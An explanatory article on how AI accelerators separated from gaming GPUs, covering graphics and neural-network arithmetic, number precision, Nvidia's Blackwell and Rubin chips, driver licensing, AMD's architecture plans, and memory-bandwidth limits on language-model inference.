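# How AI chips separated from gaming GPUs, and what it means for the supply of AI hardware

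## Why graphics chips were good at AI

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that draws images for a screen by doing many small calculations at the same time. Companies first sold GPUs to video game players. In the early 2010s AI researchers showed that the same cards could train neural networks far faster than ordinary processors, and chip makers have since developed separate products for AI buyers. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls these products AI accelerators, meaning processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Some of them, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, descend from graphics chips and are called data-centre GPUs. Others, such as Google's TPU, were not developed from graphics chips. A gaming GPU is a consumer product, such as a GeForce card from Nvidia or a Radeon card from its rival AMD. Nvidia sells both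 gaming and data-centre GPUs, and most of the early history of the split concerns its products.

### How a GPU draws a frame

A game stores a scene as a mesh of triangles, which the GPU has to turn into a picture many times a second. *GPU Computing* (Owens, Houston and colleagues, 2008) describes this work in stages. The chip first computes where each corner of each triangle (a vertex) falls on the flat screen. It then joins the vertices into triangles and finds which pixels each triangle covers. Each triangle produces a fragment for every pixel it covers, which is a candidate for that pixel's colour, so a pixel has several fragments where objects overlap. A small program then works out each fragment's colour from the lighting and from surface images held in memory. Finally, the chip usually keeps the fragment nearest to the viewer and discards the rest.

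Moving a vertex to its place on the screen takes one multiplication of a 4×4 grid of numbers by a list of four numbers, plus a division for perspective (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, 2021). The grid multiplication alone takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, so a scene of 100,000 vertices takes about 2.8 million operations per frame at this stage. Colouring the fragments takes far more. Owens and colleagues estimate that real-time graphics requires billions of pixels a second with hundreds of operations or more for each, or at least hundreds of billions of operations a second.

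A GPU can process each vertex without the results for any other, and the same is true of fragments, so it can run one program on a great many of them at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, suits work in which each step depends on the one before, and its designers try to finish each step quickly. GPU designers accept that a single graphics operation may take thousands of clock cycles, compared with about 20 on a CPU, as long as thousands of operations run at once. Players cannot notice the delay because the eye works over milliseconds and a processor operation takes nanoseconds.

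Designers also save space by sharing circuits. According to a University of Illinois course text, one set of control circuits in a GPU drives many copies of the circuits that do the arithmetic. This makes the chip inefficient at running programs that branch. On the GPUs of 2008, if the fragments in a block of about 16 needed different branches of a program, the hardware ran both branches for all of them. Work that repeats one operation over a large grid of numbers, without branching, avoids that waste.

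### What a neural network computes

Neural networks involve that kind of work. A network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer's outputs are mostly weighted sums of its inputs. The weights are the network's parameters. Training sets them by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting each parameter slightly. Inference is running the finished network to produce output. In a language model, the examples are text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token enters the network as a list of numbers.

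In this example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs processes two tokens at once. The left grid below holds the layer's four parameters, with one row for each output. The middle grid holds the tokens, one in each column.

```
| 2  1 |     | 1  4 |     |  7  10 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 5  2 |  =  | 23  20 |
```

The 7 is 2×1 + 1×5, and the 10 beside it is 2×4 + 1×2. The 23 is 3×1 + 4×5, and the 20 is 3×4 + 4×2. That makes eight multiplications and four additions. None of the four answers depends on another, so four arithmetic units could compute them at the same time. Engineers would normally count 16 operations rather than 12, because they allow one addition for every multiplication, as if each product were added to a running total that starts at zero. By this convention, multiplying a grid of m rows and k columns by a grid of k rows and n columns takes 2 × m × k × n operations. *Efficient Large-Scale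 Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) uses the same convention.

That paper also gives the operation count for one layer of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the model represents each token by h numbers and reads s tokens together, one layer takes 24sh² + 4s²h operations. The first term comes from multiplying the tokens by grids of parameters, and the second comes from attention, the step that lets each token draw on the other tokens in the text. With h at 4,096 and s at 2,048, the formula gives about 893 billion operations.

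That is the number of operations needed to run the layer forwards. Training adds a backward pass to find out how each parameter should change, which takes twice as many operations as the forward pass and brings the total to about 2.7 trillion. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the inputs and one for the parameters, and each takes as many operations as the original. Large models have dozens of layers, and their developers train them on trillions of tokens.

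*Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) reports that matrix-type multiplication made up 99.80% of the operations in one layer of BERT, an early Google language model, but took only 61% of the running time. The remaining 0.2% of operations took the other 39%, and many of them spend most of their time moving numbers to and from memory. A chip that only multiplied faster would soon be limited by these other operations.

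Graphics and neural networks need only some of the same hardware. Both multiply matrices, since moving a vertex is a small matrix multiplication, but neural networks don't use the circuits that find which pixels a triangle covers or which fragment is nearest. AI work relies on the GPU's many arithmetic units and the fast memory that supplies them with data.

### Operations per second, precision, dies and wafers

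Chip makers state speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. They calculate peak speed by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the clock rate and by the number of operations each unit completes per cycle. For Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, University of Washington course notes multiply 432 units by 1.41 billion cycles per second and 512 operations per cycle to get 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the forward and backward passes through the layer above would take about nine thousandths of a second. Real programs run below the peak, partly because the units sit idle until data arrives.

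The A100 figure holds for 16-bit numbers. Precision is the number of bits used to store each number, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding but more speed. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* (Smith, 2016) lists speeds that fit this rule exactly for the Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2016: 5.3 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, 10.6 trillion at 32 and 21.2 trillion at 16. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits, but neural networks tolerate rounding well, and the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Comparing two chips' speeds is therefore of little use unless both are measured at the same precision.

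Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon typically 300 millimetres across. They then cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies and seal the good ones in protective packages, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the policy institute IAPS. The P100's die measures 610 square millimetres. A wafer has the area of about 115 such dies, but fewer fit because space at the round edge is wasted. Data-centre and gaming chips compete for wafers when they are made on the same production lines.

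### From gaming cards to the first data-centre chips

In 1999 Nvidia released the GeForce 256, the first chip called a GPU. Its hardware performed a fixed sequence of calculations, and games could change only the settings. Nvidia let programmers write their own vertex programs in 2001 and fragment programs in 2002, and scientists soon noticed how much arithmetic a cheap gaming card could do. According to Dally and colleagues, a GeForce 6 card peaked at 108 billion operations a second, while a CPU of the time managed 8 billion. That speed was awkward to use because researchers had to express a physics problem as instructions for drawing textured triangles, then read the answer from the resulting image.

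CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on GPUs, let people program the chip in a language close to C instead of disguising their calculations as graphics work. Accounts differ on whether it dates from 2006 or 2007. An early version came with the GeForce 8800 gaming card in late 2006. Nvidia (2007) released a public beta on 16 February 2007, suggesting uses in oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling, and version 1.0 followed in June, according to Nvidia's release notes. The notes also show that the software was still close to its gaming origins, since a single program launch had to finish within five seconds on a card that was driving a display. John Nickolls, Nvidia's director of architecture, pitched CUDA as a use for idle hardware, saying that a GPU is "just sitting there in your PC most of the time", as TechSpot reported in *Nvidia CUDA arriving in June* (2007).

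Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.3 million images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that on an earlier edition of the ImageNet contest, the standard test in the field, the right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses 18.9% of the time, considerably better than any previous result. AlexNet then won the 2012 contest by such a wide margin that most computer vision researchers switched from hand-designed methods to neural networks. Dally and colleagues, two of the three of whom worked at Nvidia at the time, credit GPUs with making this shift possible. They note that the core algorithms dated from the 1980s or earlier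 and that large image collections existed by 2005, but researchers had lacked fast, cheap, programmable arithmetic.

Up to this point Nvidia had mostly put the same chips into gaming cards and into Tesla, its line for scientific computing. The Tesla K80 was arguably the first exception, although the P100 of April 2016 often gets the credit. The K80's GK210 chip was a reworked version of an existing design with twice the on-chip working memory, and Smith (2014), in *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K80, GK210 GPU*, expected it to be the first Nvidia GPU that never reached a consumer card. With the P100, Nvidia went much further and designed two large chips in the same generation, GP100 for servers and GP102 for graphics. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Titan X Pascal 12 GB Review* (2016), Nvidia left 64-bit arithmetic units out of GP102 because they take up space on the die and do nothing for games,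 and it also gave the chip cheaper memory.

That first clean break owed at least as much to scientific computing as to AI. When Nvidia announced the P100 in *Five Architectural Breakthroughs Enable Servers to Deliver Over 12x Greater Performance* (2016), it advertised molecular simulation and weather forecasting alongside the training of AlexNet, and 64-bit speed matters far more for simulation than for neural networks. Nvidia added a circuit specifically for AI, the Tensor Core, in the Tesla V100, announced on 10 May 2017 (Nvidia, 2017). Tensor Cores multiply 4×4 grids of 16-bit numbers in a single instruction that does 128 operations. They raised the chip's 16-bit speed to about 125 trillion operations a second, roughly six times that of the P100. Neither the P100's chip nor the V100's ever appeared in a GeForce card. Before the V100 was announced, Google had already put its first TPU,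 a processor for neural networks alone, to work in its data centres.

### Three meanings of "divergence"

People who say AI chips have diverged from gaming GPUs may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The separation of AI chips from gaming GPUs may mean that the two have different circuits on their dies. For example, the Titan X graphics card and the Tesla P100, both from 2016, each have 3,584 of Nvidia's basic arithmetic units, but AnandTech noted in *NVIDIA Announces “NVIDIA Titan X” Video Card* (2016) that the underlying GPUs are very different. The separation is still only partial, since both chips belong to Nvidia's Pascal generation and run CUDA programs.

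They may instead mean different product lines that a company builds from one design. Nvidia sold the GK110B chip in the Tesla K40, a $5,499 card for scientific computing, and also put two of them on the GeForce GTX Titan Z, as Tom's Hardware shows in *Nvidia's New GK210 GPU Powers Dual-GPU Tesla K80 For Accelerated Computing* (2014). The two cards sold at different prices to different buyers.

The separation of AI chips from gaming GPUs may also refer to a change in customers and revenue. In 2012, the leading buyers of hardware for neural networks included academics with two gaming cards. A single frontier AI project now needs tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and Nvidia earns far more from data centres than from gamers. This shift could have happened even if Nvidia had kept selling both groups the same chip.

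## How the processor changed: what AI chips drop and what they add

Nvidia's Blackwell generation is a good test of whether AI chips and gaming GPUs have different circuits, because it includes both kinds of chip and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them on closely related production processes. The largest Blackwell gaming chip, GB202, goes into the GeForce RTX 5090 card. The data-centre chip consists of two dies that work as one processor, and goes into the B200 accelerator, among other products. Its successor, Rubin, is now shipping.

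All three chips consist largely of copies of one building block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM), a group of arithmetic units with its own small memory. Each SM in the two Blackwell chips contains 128 general-purpose arithmetic units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, and four Tensor Cores, the matrix multipliers that first appeared in the V100.

The GB202 figures below come from Nvidia's architecture paper on its gaming chips, and most of the Rubin figures come from Nvidia's technical description of that chip. Most of the figures for the data-centre Blackwell chip come from Nvidia's post on the later Ultra version. The area of the Blackwell dies comes from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), and the B200's launch power comes from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*.

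| | RTX 5090 (GB202) | Data-centre Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 92.2 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Dies | one, 750 mm² | two, over 1,600 mm² together | two, close to the maximum size |
| SMs | 170 in use, of 192 | 160 (Ultra version) | 224 |
| Ray-tracing units | 170 | none listed | none listed |
| Raster output units | 176 | none listed | none listed |
| Matrix units (Tensor Cores) | 680 | 640 (Ultra version) | 896 |
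| Matrix number formats | 16, 8, 6 and 4 bits | 16, 8, 6 and 4 bits | 16, 8, 6 and 4 bits |
| 8-bit operations per second | 0.84 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | 1.7 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion |
| Memory | 32 GB GDDR7, 1.8 TB/s | 192 GB HBM3e, 8 TB/s | 288 GB HBM4, up to 22 TB/s |
| Scale-up link | none | NVLink 5, 1.8 TB/s | NVLink 6, 3.6 TB/s |
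| Power | 575 W | 1,000 to 1,200 W | about 2,500 W, with a share of the site |

The speeds in the table are "dense" ones. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip some numbers because they are zero. Its headline figure for Rubin, 50 quadrillion operations a second, is a sparse speed. Nvidia's product page for Rubin lists slightly lower memory and link speeds than the table, at 19.2 and 3 terabytes a second. The page also gives 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per GPU, but this includes power for the site's CPUs and networking, so the chip itself draws less.

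### The units that only graphics needs

Most of the special-purpose circuits on GB202 handle one step in drawing a frame. Raster engines find which pixels each triangle covers. Texture units fetch samples from the images that wrap a game's surfaces and blend neighbouring samples, so that a wall looks smooth from any distance. The RTX 5090 has 680 texture units, each producing one blended sample per clock cycle, for a total of about 1.6 trillion samples a second at 2.4 billion cycles a second. Raster output units (ROPs) then keep the nearest fragment, mix in any transparent ones and write the pixel to memory. The card's 176 ROPs can write 424 billion pixels a second.

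Ray-tracing units, or RT Cores, are newer. They follow rays of light through a scene to work out shadows and reflections, which means finding the first triangle each ray hits. Testing a ray against every triangle would take too long, so the game first sorts the triangles into boxes inside larger boxes. If a ray misses a box, the RT Core skips everything inside it. If each box is split in two, a scene of a million triangles needs about 20 levels of boxes, so a ray may need tens of tests instead of a million. Blackwell's RT Cores test rays against triangles twice as fast as the previous generation's. They also have a new circuit for hair, which Nvidia says is about twice as fast as rendering hair from triangles and uses about a fifth of the memory.

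Neural networks use none of these circuits because each can do little besides its own job. An RT Core finds what a ray hits, and programmers cannot make it add up weighted inputs. ROPs compare depths and mix colours. A texture unit blends neighbouring values, whereas a matrix multiplication needs each parameter exactly as stored in memory.

When Nvidia describes the SMs in its data-centre Blackwell chip, it mentions neither RT Cores nor ROPs. It does mention circuits that decode video and JPEG images, which are useful for training models on pictures and film. The RTX 5090 also has video decoders, plus three video encoders, which players use to record or stream their games, and outputs for a monitor. Nvidia still calls the groups of SMs in the data-centre chip "Graphics Processing Clusters".

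### Bigger matrix units and faster exponentials

Much of the difference between the two Blackwell chips comes from their matrix units. Nvidia calls these units fifth-generation Tensor Cores in both chips and puts four in each SM, but the data-centre ones do far more work per cycle. The RTX 5090 peaks at 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second from 170 SMs running at 2.407 billion cycles a second. That is 2,048 operations per SM per cycle, or 1,024 multiplications with their additions. Tirumala and Wong put the data-centre SM at 8,192 multiplications with their additions per cycle, eight times as many. The ratio is also eight at 16 bits and at 4 bits.

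Larger matrix units leave room for fewer SMs. A full GB202 has 192 SMs on 750 mm², or one for every 4 mm². The data-centre chip has 160 on more than 1,600 mm², or one for every 10 mm². These averages include the whole die, with its memory controllers and links, so they exaggerate the size of an SM, but they show roughly how differently Nvidia used a similar number of transistors per square millimetre.

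Rubin takes this further. It has 3.6 times as many transistors as the RTX 5090, but in the ordinary 32-bit arithmetic that games use for much of their lighting, its peak speed is only 24% higher, at 130 trillion operations a second against 105 trillion. At 8 bits it is 21 times as fast. Nvidia has put the additional transistors into matrix multiplication and the memory and links that supply it, and has barely increased general-purpose speed.

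Part of the increase comes from a change in how the Tensor Core multiplies grids. Each number in the result is a sum of k products, where k is the number of columns in the first grid, and the core adds these up over several passes. Rubin's Tensor Cores handle twice as many of these products per pass, so a multiplication that takes four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. Nvidia says it made the change because developers now split large models across many GPUs, so each GPU computes a smaller slice of the result, but k often stays as large as before.

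The data-centre SM also has 256 kilobytes of Tensor Memory beside the Tensor Cores, which use it to keep intermediate results instead of sending them back to main memory. Nvidia does not list Tensor Memory for GB202. Many of a transformer's non-matrix operations spend most of their time moving data, so storage close to the arithmetic units can save more time than another multiplier would.

As matrix units get faster, slower steps also take up a larger share of the running time. In attention, the model computes a score for how relevant each token is to another, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. This step, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tensor Cores cannot compute exponentials, so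 separate circuits called special function units do it. Blackwell's compute 5 trillion exponentials a second, and Blackwell Ultra's compute 10.7 trillion, though the two chips have the same number of transistors. Per SM and per cycle, Rubin computes 16-bit exponentials four times as fast as the original Blackwell chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Designers of a gaming chip would have little reason to use transistors this way.

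### Fewer bits per number

Chip makers have relied heavily on shorter numbers for speed. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that adds detail, much like scientific notation. One common 8-bit format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. Multiplying two fractions works like long multiplication, with every digit of one multiplied by every digit of the other. Multipliers for shorter numbers therefore take up much less space, so more of them fit on a chip. The chip's wiring and memory can also deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long.

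According to Tirumala and Wong, a data-centre Blackwell SM performs 4,096 multiply-and-add pairs per cycle at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 bits and 16,384 at 4 bits. Shorter numbers therefore account for a good part of the speed increases that Nvidia advertises. Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, peaked at 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, and Blackwell peaks at 10 quadrillion 4-bit ones, so it looks five times as fast. Halving the number of bits contributed a factor of two, and using two dies instead of one contributed another factor of two, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for all other changes to the die.

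The RTX 5090 got a similar boost. Its 8-bit speed is 27% higher than that of its predecessor, the RTX 4090, but Nvidia reports that it generates an image with the FLUX.dev model in about 5 seconds instead of 15. Nvidia ran the new card at 4 bits and the old one at 16, so the difference reflects the number format as much as the card.

Four bits can represent only 16 different patterns. In the usual 4-bit format, the non-negative values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which are too coarse for a model's parameters because most of those are much smaller than 0.5. Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, solves this with shared multipliers called scales. The software divides the parameters into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale, and the whole grid of parameters shares one more 32-bit scale. If the two scales multiply to 0.01 for a block, the software divides the parameters 0.031,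 −0.012 and 0.058 by 0.01 to get 3.1, −1.2 and 5.8. It rounds these to 3, −1 and 6, and the chip reads them as 0.03, −0.01 and 0.06.

A block of 16 numbers takes up 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, compared with 128 bits at 8 bits per number, so it needs about 1.8 times less memory. The drawback is coarser rounding. Tirumala and Wong report that Nemotron-4 340B, a language model made by Nvidia, scored 81.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, at both 16 bits and 4 bits. A smaller Nemotron model scored 64.2 at 16 bits and 64.5 at 4. This is good evidence that 4 bits can be enough for running a finished model, although it comes from the chip's maker and from one test. Training is harder because it depends on adding up many tiny adjustments that coarse rounding can wipe out.

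Epoch AI concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, and that there is little or no room to go below 4 bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, a speedup of roughly eight times by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Only two more halvings would reach a single bit, and a 2-bit number has just four possible values. Further speed has to come mainly from more transistors, better designs and more dies. Rubin, for example, uses the same NVFP4 format as Blackwell and is 3.5 times as fast in it, but it needed 1.6 times as many transistors, a newer TSMC process and considerably more power.

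Rubin's speed also varies more across number formats than Blackwell's does. At 16 bits, Rubin reaches 4 quadrillion operations a second, 60% more than Blackwell's 2.5 quadrillion. Buyers whose software still uses 16-bit numbers therefore gain much less than the headline speed suggests.

Nvidia has let 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, fall behind. The Tesla P100 of 2016 ran it at a quarter of its 16-bit speed. Rubin runs it at 33 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of its 16-bit speed. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* points out that this is slower than Hopper, a chip four years older. Nvidia says software can reach 200 trillion by emulating 64-bit arithmetic on the Tensor Cores, but HWCooling does not regard this as a full replacement. The RTX 5090's GB202 chip is slower still, at about a third of the P100's 64-bit speed. Nvidia gave it 384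 64-bit units only so that programs containing such numbers give correct answers. The first data-centre chips separated from gaming cards partly to serve simulation, but by this measure Nvidia's AI chips have since moved away from it.

### What gaming and AI chips still share

Nvidia disputes that it builds two separate kinds of processor. *RTX 5090*, a talk by an Nvidia employee (Blackstein, 2025), presents Blackwell as a single architecture used in everything from data centres to desktops. There is a lot to support this. Programmers use CUDA for both gaming and data-centre chips, so a student can develop a program on a GeForce card and run it on a B200 later. Both kinds of chip also got 4-bit matrix arithmetic in the same generation.

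The gaming chip also uses its matrix units for games. Nvidia's DLSS software renders each frame at a lower resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the missing pixels. It can also generate up to three extra frames for each rendered one. A card that renders a quarter of the pixels in one frame out of four calculates only one pixel in 16 the traditional way. Gaming GPUs now depend on the same arithmetic as AI accelerators, and Nvidia has redesigned other parts of them to suit that arithmetic. GB202 contains a small dedicated processor that schedules AI models and graphics side by side, so that running a game character's language model doesn't make the picture stutter. Nvidia has also doubled the whole-number arithmetic the general-purpose units can do per cycle, which helps programs that run tiny neural networks while colouring each pixel.

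Nvidia also sells GB202 outside gaming, on the RTX PRO 6000, a professional workstation card that also comes in a server edition. Blackstein explains that a company can divide this card into as many as four separate GPUs, each with its own memory and SMs, so that several people can use it at once. In one of his tests, four copies of the game Cyberpunk 2077 produced 60% more frames in total on a card divided into four than when they took turns on the whole chip.

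Blackwell data-centre and gaming chips share an architecture, but their designs differ. Nvidia states on its data-centre page that all Blackwell products have two dies, but no GeForce card with that name does. The matrix units differ eightfold in throughput, and code tuned for Tensor Memory needs another version for a gaming card. The two chips share most of their software and several kinds of circuit, but the proportions of those circuits are very different.

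### Limits of physics and choices by Nvidia

Physical limits would cause some of those differences regardless of Nvidia's sales strategy. The machines that print circuits on a wafer expose one rectangle at a time, and its size limits a single die to a little over 800 mm², according to PC Gamer's *This spectacular GB202 die shot shows just how massive Nvidia's RTX 5090*. GB202 is close to that limit, at 750 mm², so fitting Tensor Cores as large as the data-centre ones would have meant removing something that games need. Data-centre buyers have no use for RT Cores, so the same limit is a reason to leave them out of data-centre chips and use the space for larger Tensor Cores. Cooling needs also differ, because air can cool a 575-watt card in a desktop computer, but a rack of 72 chips at over 1,000 watts each needs liquid cooling.

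Even so, size alone does not keep a data-centre chip out of consumer computers. In 2017 Nvidia put the V100's 815 mm² die on the Titan V, a $2,999 card that it marketed to gamers for a while, though not under the GeForce name. Whether such chips reached consumers depended more on price and demand than on engineering.

Memory size is the clearest example of a difference that comes from choice rather than a technical limit. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 use the same GB202 die, with 170 SMs enabled on the gaming card and 188 on the professional one. The gaming card has 32 GB of memory and the professional card has 96 GB, as Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* shows. Extra memory costs money, but the die doesn't prevent it. At 4 bits per parameter plus the shared scales, 32 GB holds about 57 billion parameters and 96 GB about 170 billion, with no room left for the text the model is working on.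 Running a model too large for 32 GB on a single GB202 therefore requires the professional card. The faster HBM on data-centre chips is a different matter because it is stacked next to the processor, rather than spread around the circuit board like GDDR, and needs costlier packaging.

In 2020 Nvidia gave the GeForce RTX 3090 a connector for NVLink, which links GPUs directly, but it left the connector off the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. Two RTX 5090s have to communicate through PCI Express, the standard slot on a PC's main board, which carries 128 gigabytes a second counting both directions. NVLink 5 carries 1,800, about 14 times as much. Link circuits take up space at the edge of the die, so Nvidia saves money by omitting them from a card that most owners use alone. Leaving them out also makes gaming cards much less useful for training large models, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

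The last barrier is the licence for Nvidia's GeForce driver, the software a GeForce card needs to be of much use. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (December 2017) reported that Nvidia had added a clause barring data-centre use of the driver except for blockchain processing. TechPowerUp saw the clause as a way to push data centres towards Nvidia's more expensive cards. An old Nvidia licence with that wording is still on the company's Singapore site.

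The current Nvidia driver licence, dated 25 February 2025, keeps the ban on datacenter use and drops the exception for blockchain. Under clause 2.8, GeForce and Titan software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment" and may run only on cards that the user owns. Another clause forbids using the driver to provide commercial hosting services unless the licence expressly allows it. A user who breaks the terms automatically loses the licence and must delete the software.

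The licence covers the driver and not the card, so buying a thousand RTX 5090s does not break it. The agreement never defines "datacenter", so it is unclear whether a university's server room or a start-up's rack in a rented office would count. The ban on datacenter use also does not apply to the RTX PRO 6000, which has the same die as the 5090, so the clause restricts how Nvidia's customers use a product rather than what the chip can do.

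### AMD split its designs and is merging them again

AMD went further than Nvidia in separating its gaming and data-centre chips, and later decided this was a mistake in at least one respect. In 2019 it replaced its single graphics architecture with two, RDNA for Radeon gaming cards and CDNA for Instinct data-centre GPUs. As with Nvidia's chips, the two lines differed in their matrix hardware, but the difference was sharper. AMD gave CDNA dedicated matrix units in 2020, but its gaming cards still had none four years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces unified UDNA GPU architecture* (2024). Nvidia had been putting Tensor Cores in its RTX gaming cards since 2018. AMD's RDNA 3 cards could only run matrix work slightly more efficiently on their general-purpose units.

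Jack Huynh, who runs AMD's computing and graphics business, announced in September 2024 that the company would reunite its gaming and data-centre architectures as one, called UDNA. He told Tom's Hardware that AMD had split them to tune each for its own work, but that having to choose between them made things difficult for developers. He also admitted that AMD had made mistakes in its gaming line by changing how memory was organised from one generation to the next, which undid programmers' tuning each time. A single architecture would let AMD use one engineering team instead of two. He hoped it would eventually attract millions of developers, compared with the four million he said Nvidia's CUDA already had.

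Huynh's reasoning suggests a limit to how far the separation can go. Separate designs let each chip use its transistors better, but a shared design gives programmers a single target, which mattered more to AMD because it had fewer programmers to begin with. Nvidia never faced so stark a choice, because it kept CUDA common to both lines while it changed the proportions of the dies.

AMD has since carried out part of the plan. In 2026 it launched the Instinct MI455X, the first chip with the CDNA 5 architecture. HWCooling's *What can Instinct MI455X tell us about RDNA 5 GPUs?* concludes that AMD has rebuilt its data-centre design on an architecture from its gaming line, though some of the article's claims about the gaming side are based on leaks. AMD has kept separate names for the two lines. HWCooling's *AMD reveals GPU and APU plans* (2025) describes a roadmap with "CDNA Next" for the accelerators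 due in 2027 and RDNA 5 for gaming.

AMD can use a common architecture for its Instinct and Radeon chips without using the same die. It can share instructions and memory organisation across both lines and still omit ray-tracing units from Instinct chips, which need them no more than a B200 does. How much the two lines will have in common will become clear when someone can take apart an RDNA 5 Radeon card. According to *AMD's RDNA 5 gaming GPUs are coming late next year* (Nasir, 2026), card makers at the Computex trade show in June 2026 expected the first of these cards in the second half of 2027, though a few thought early 2028 more likely.

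## Memory, packaging and links between chips

The B200 does five to six times as many 8-bit operations a second as the RTX 5090, and its memory delivers data about 4.5 times as fast. When a language model writes an answer for one person, only memory speed matters, because both chips finish their arithmetic long before the next numbers arrive. Much of the extra cost of an AI accelerator goes toward moving data faster.

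### The roofline formula

Engineers use the roofline model, which Williams and colleagues published in 2009, to work out whether arithmetic or memory will limit a program. They first count the program's operations per byte, meaning how many operations it does for each byte that travels between the memory and the processor. The formula is then:

```
attainable speed = min(peak operations per second,
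                       memory bandwidth × operations per byte)
```

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. If a chip's bandwidth is 8 trillion bytes a second and a program does two operations per byte, the program cannot exceed 16 trillion operations a second, however many arithmetic units the chip has. On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. This shape gives the roofline model its name. The line flattens where the number of operations per byte equals the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth.

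*GQLA* (2026) puts this balance point at about 295 operations per byte for the H800, a version of Nvidia's Hopper chip for the Chinese market. The H20-3e, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, has about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic speed but faster memory, and its balance point is about 31. According to the formula, a program that does one operation per byte should run faster on the H20-3e.

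### One user, one token at a time

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it reads the prompt and can process all the tokens together. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, needs all its weights at each step of decode. They take up far more space than the working memory on the processor die, so most chips read them from main memory again for every token. (A few inference chips keep the weights in on-chip memory instead.)

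A dense model with 24 billion parameters at 8 bits each has 24 GB of weights. At two operations per parameter, generating a token takes 48 billion operations and reads 24 billion bytes, which is two operations per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise gives roughly one to two operations per byte for single-token decode.

At two operations per byte, the B200's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth supports 16 trillion operations a second. At 48 billion operations per token, that limits it to 333 tokens a second. Dividing the bandwidth by the size of the weights gives the same limit. The RTX 5090, with 1.8 TB/s, is limited to about 75 tokens a second. Lenovo Press lists the dense 8-bit speed of the B200's arithmetic units as 4.5 quadrillion operations a second, enough for about 94,000 tokens a second, so one user can use less than half a percent of it.

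These bandwidths match the datasheets, apart from some rounding. TechPowerUp lists 512 data wires for the RTX 5090, each carrying 28 gigabits a second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page confirms the 512-bit connection. Nvidia lists 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,440 GB of memory for the DGX B200, a server with eight of the data-centre chips. That is 8 TB/s and 180 GB per chip. The memory is 12 GB less than Nvidia announced for the chip at launch. Lenovo Press puts the bandwidth at 7.7 TB/s per chip, which would lower the limit to about 320 tokens a second.

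Real programs run slower than these limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses the same division to calculate the shortest possible time for a step, and compares it with the median of 30 measured steps on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) instead measures bandwidth on the device itself, for consumer hardware such as the RTX 4090. It identifies the speed of the card's own memory as the main bottleneck in running language models on such cards.

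### Sharing the weights among many users

A company that serves many people can process their requests in a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once per step and uses it to produce one token for every user. With 32 users, the 24 GB model does 64 operations per byte instead of two. The B200's limit rises to about 10,700 tokens a second in total, and each user can still get 333. If the weights were the only data to read, the batch could grow to about 280 users on the B200, or about 230 on the RTX 5090, before the arithmetic units became the limit.

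Prefill benefits in the same way, because a prompt of 2,048 tokens uses each weight 2,048 times per read. According to *FengHuang* (2025), the Qwen3 model needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. Training also processes whole texts at once, so it uses a chip's arithmetic capacity much better than decode for a single user. *FengHuang* also reports that prefill has been moving closer to being limited by memory as models have become sparser, using only some of their parameters for each token.

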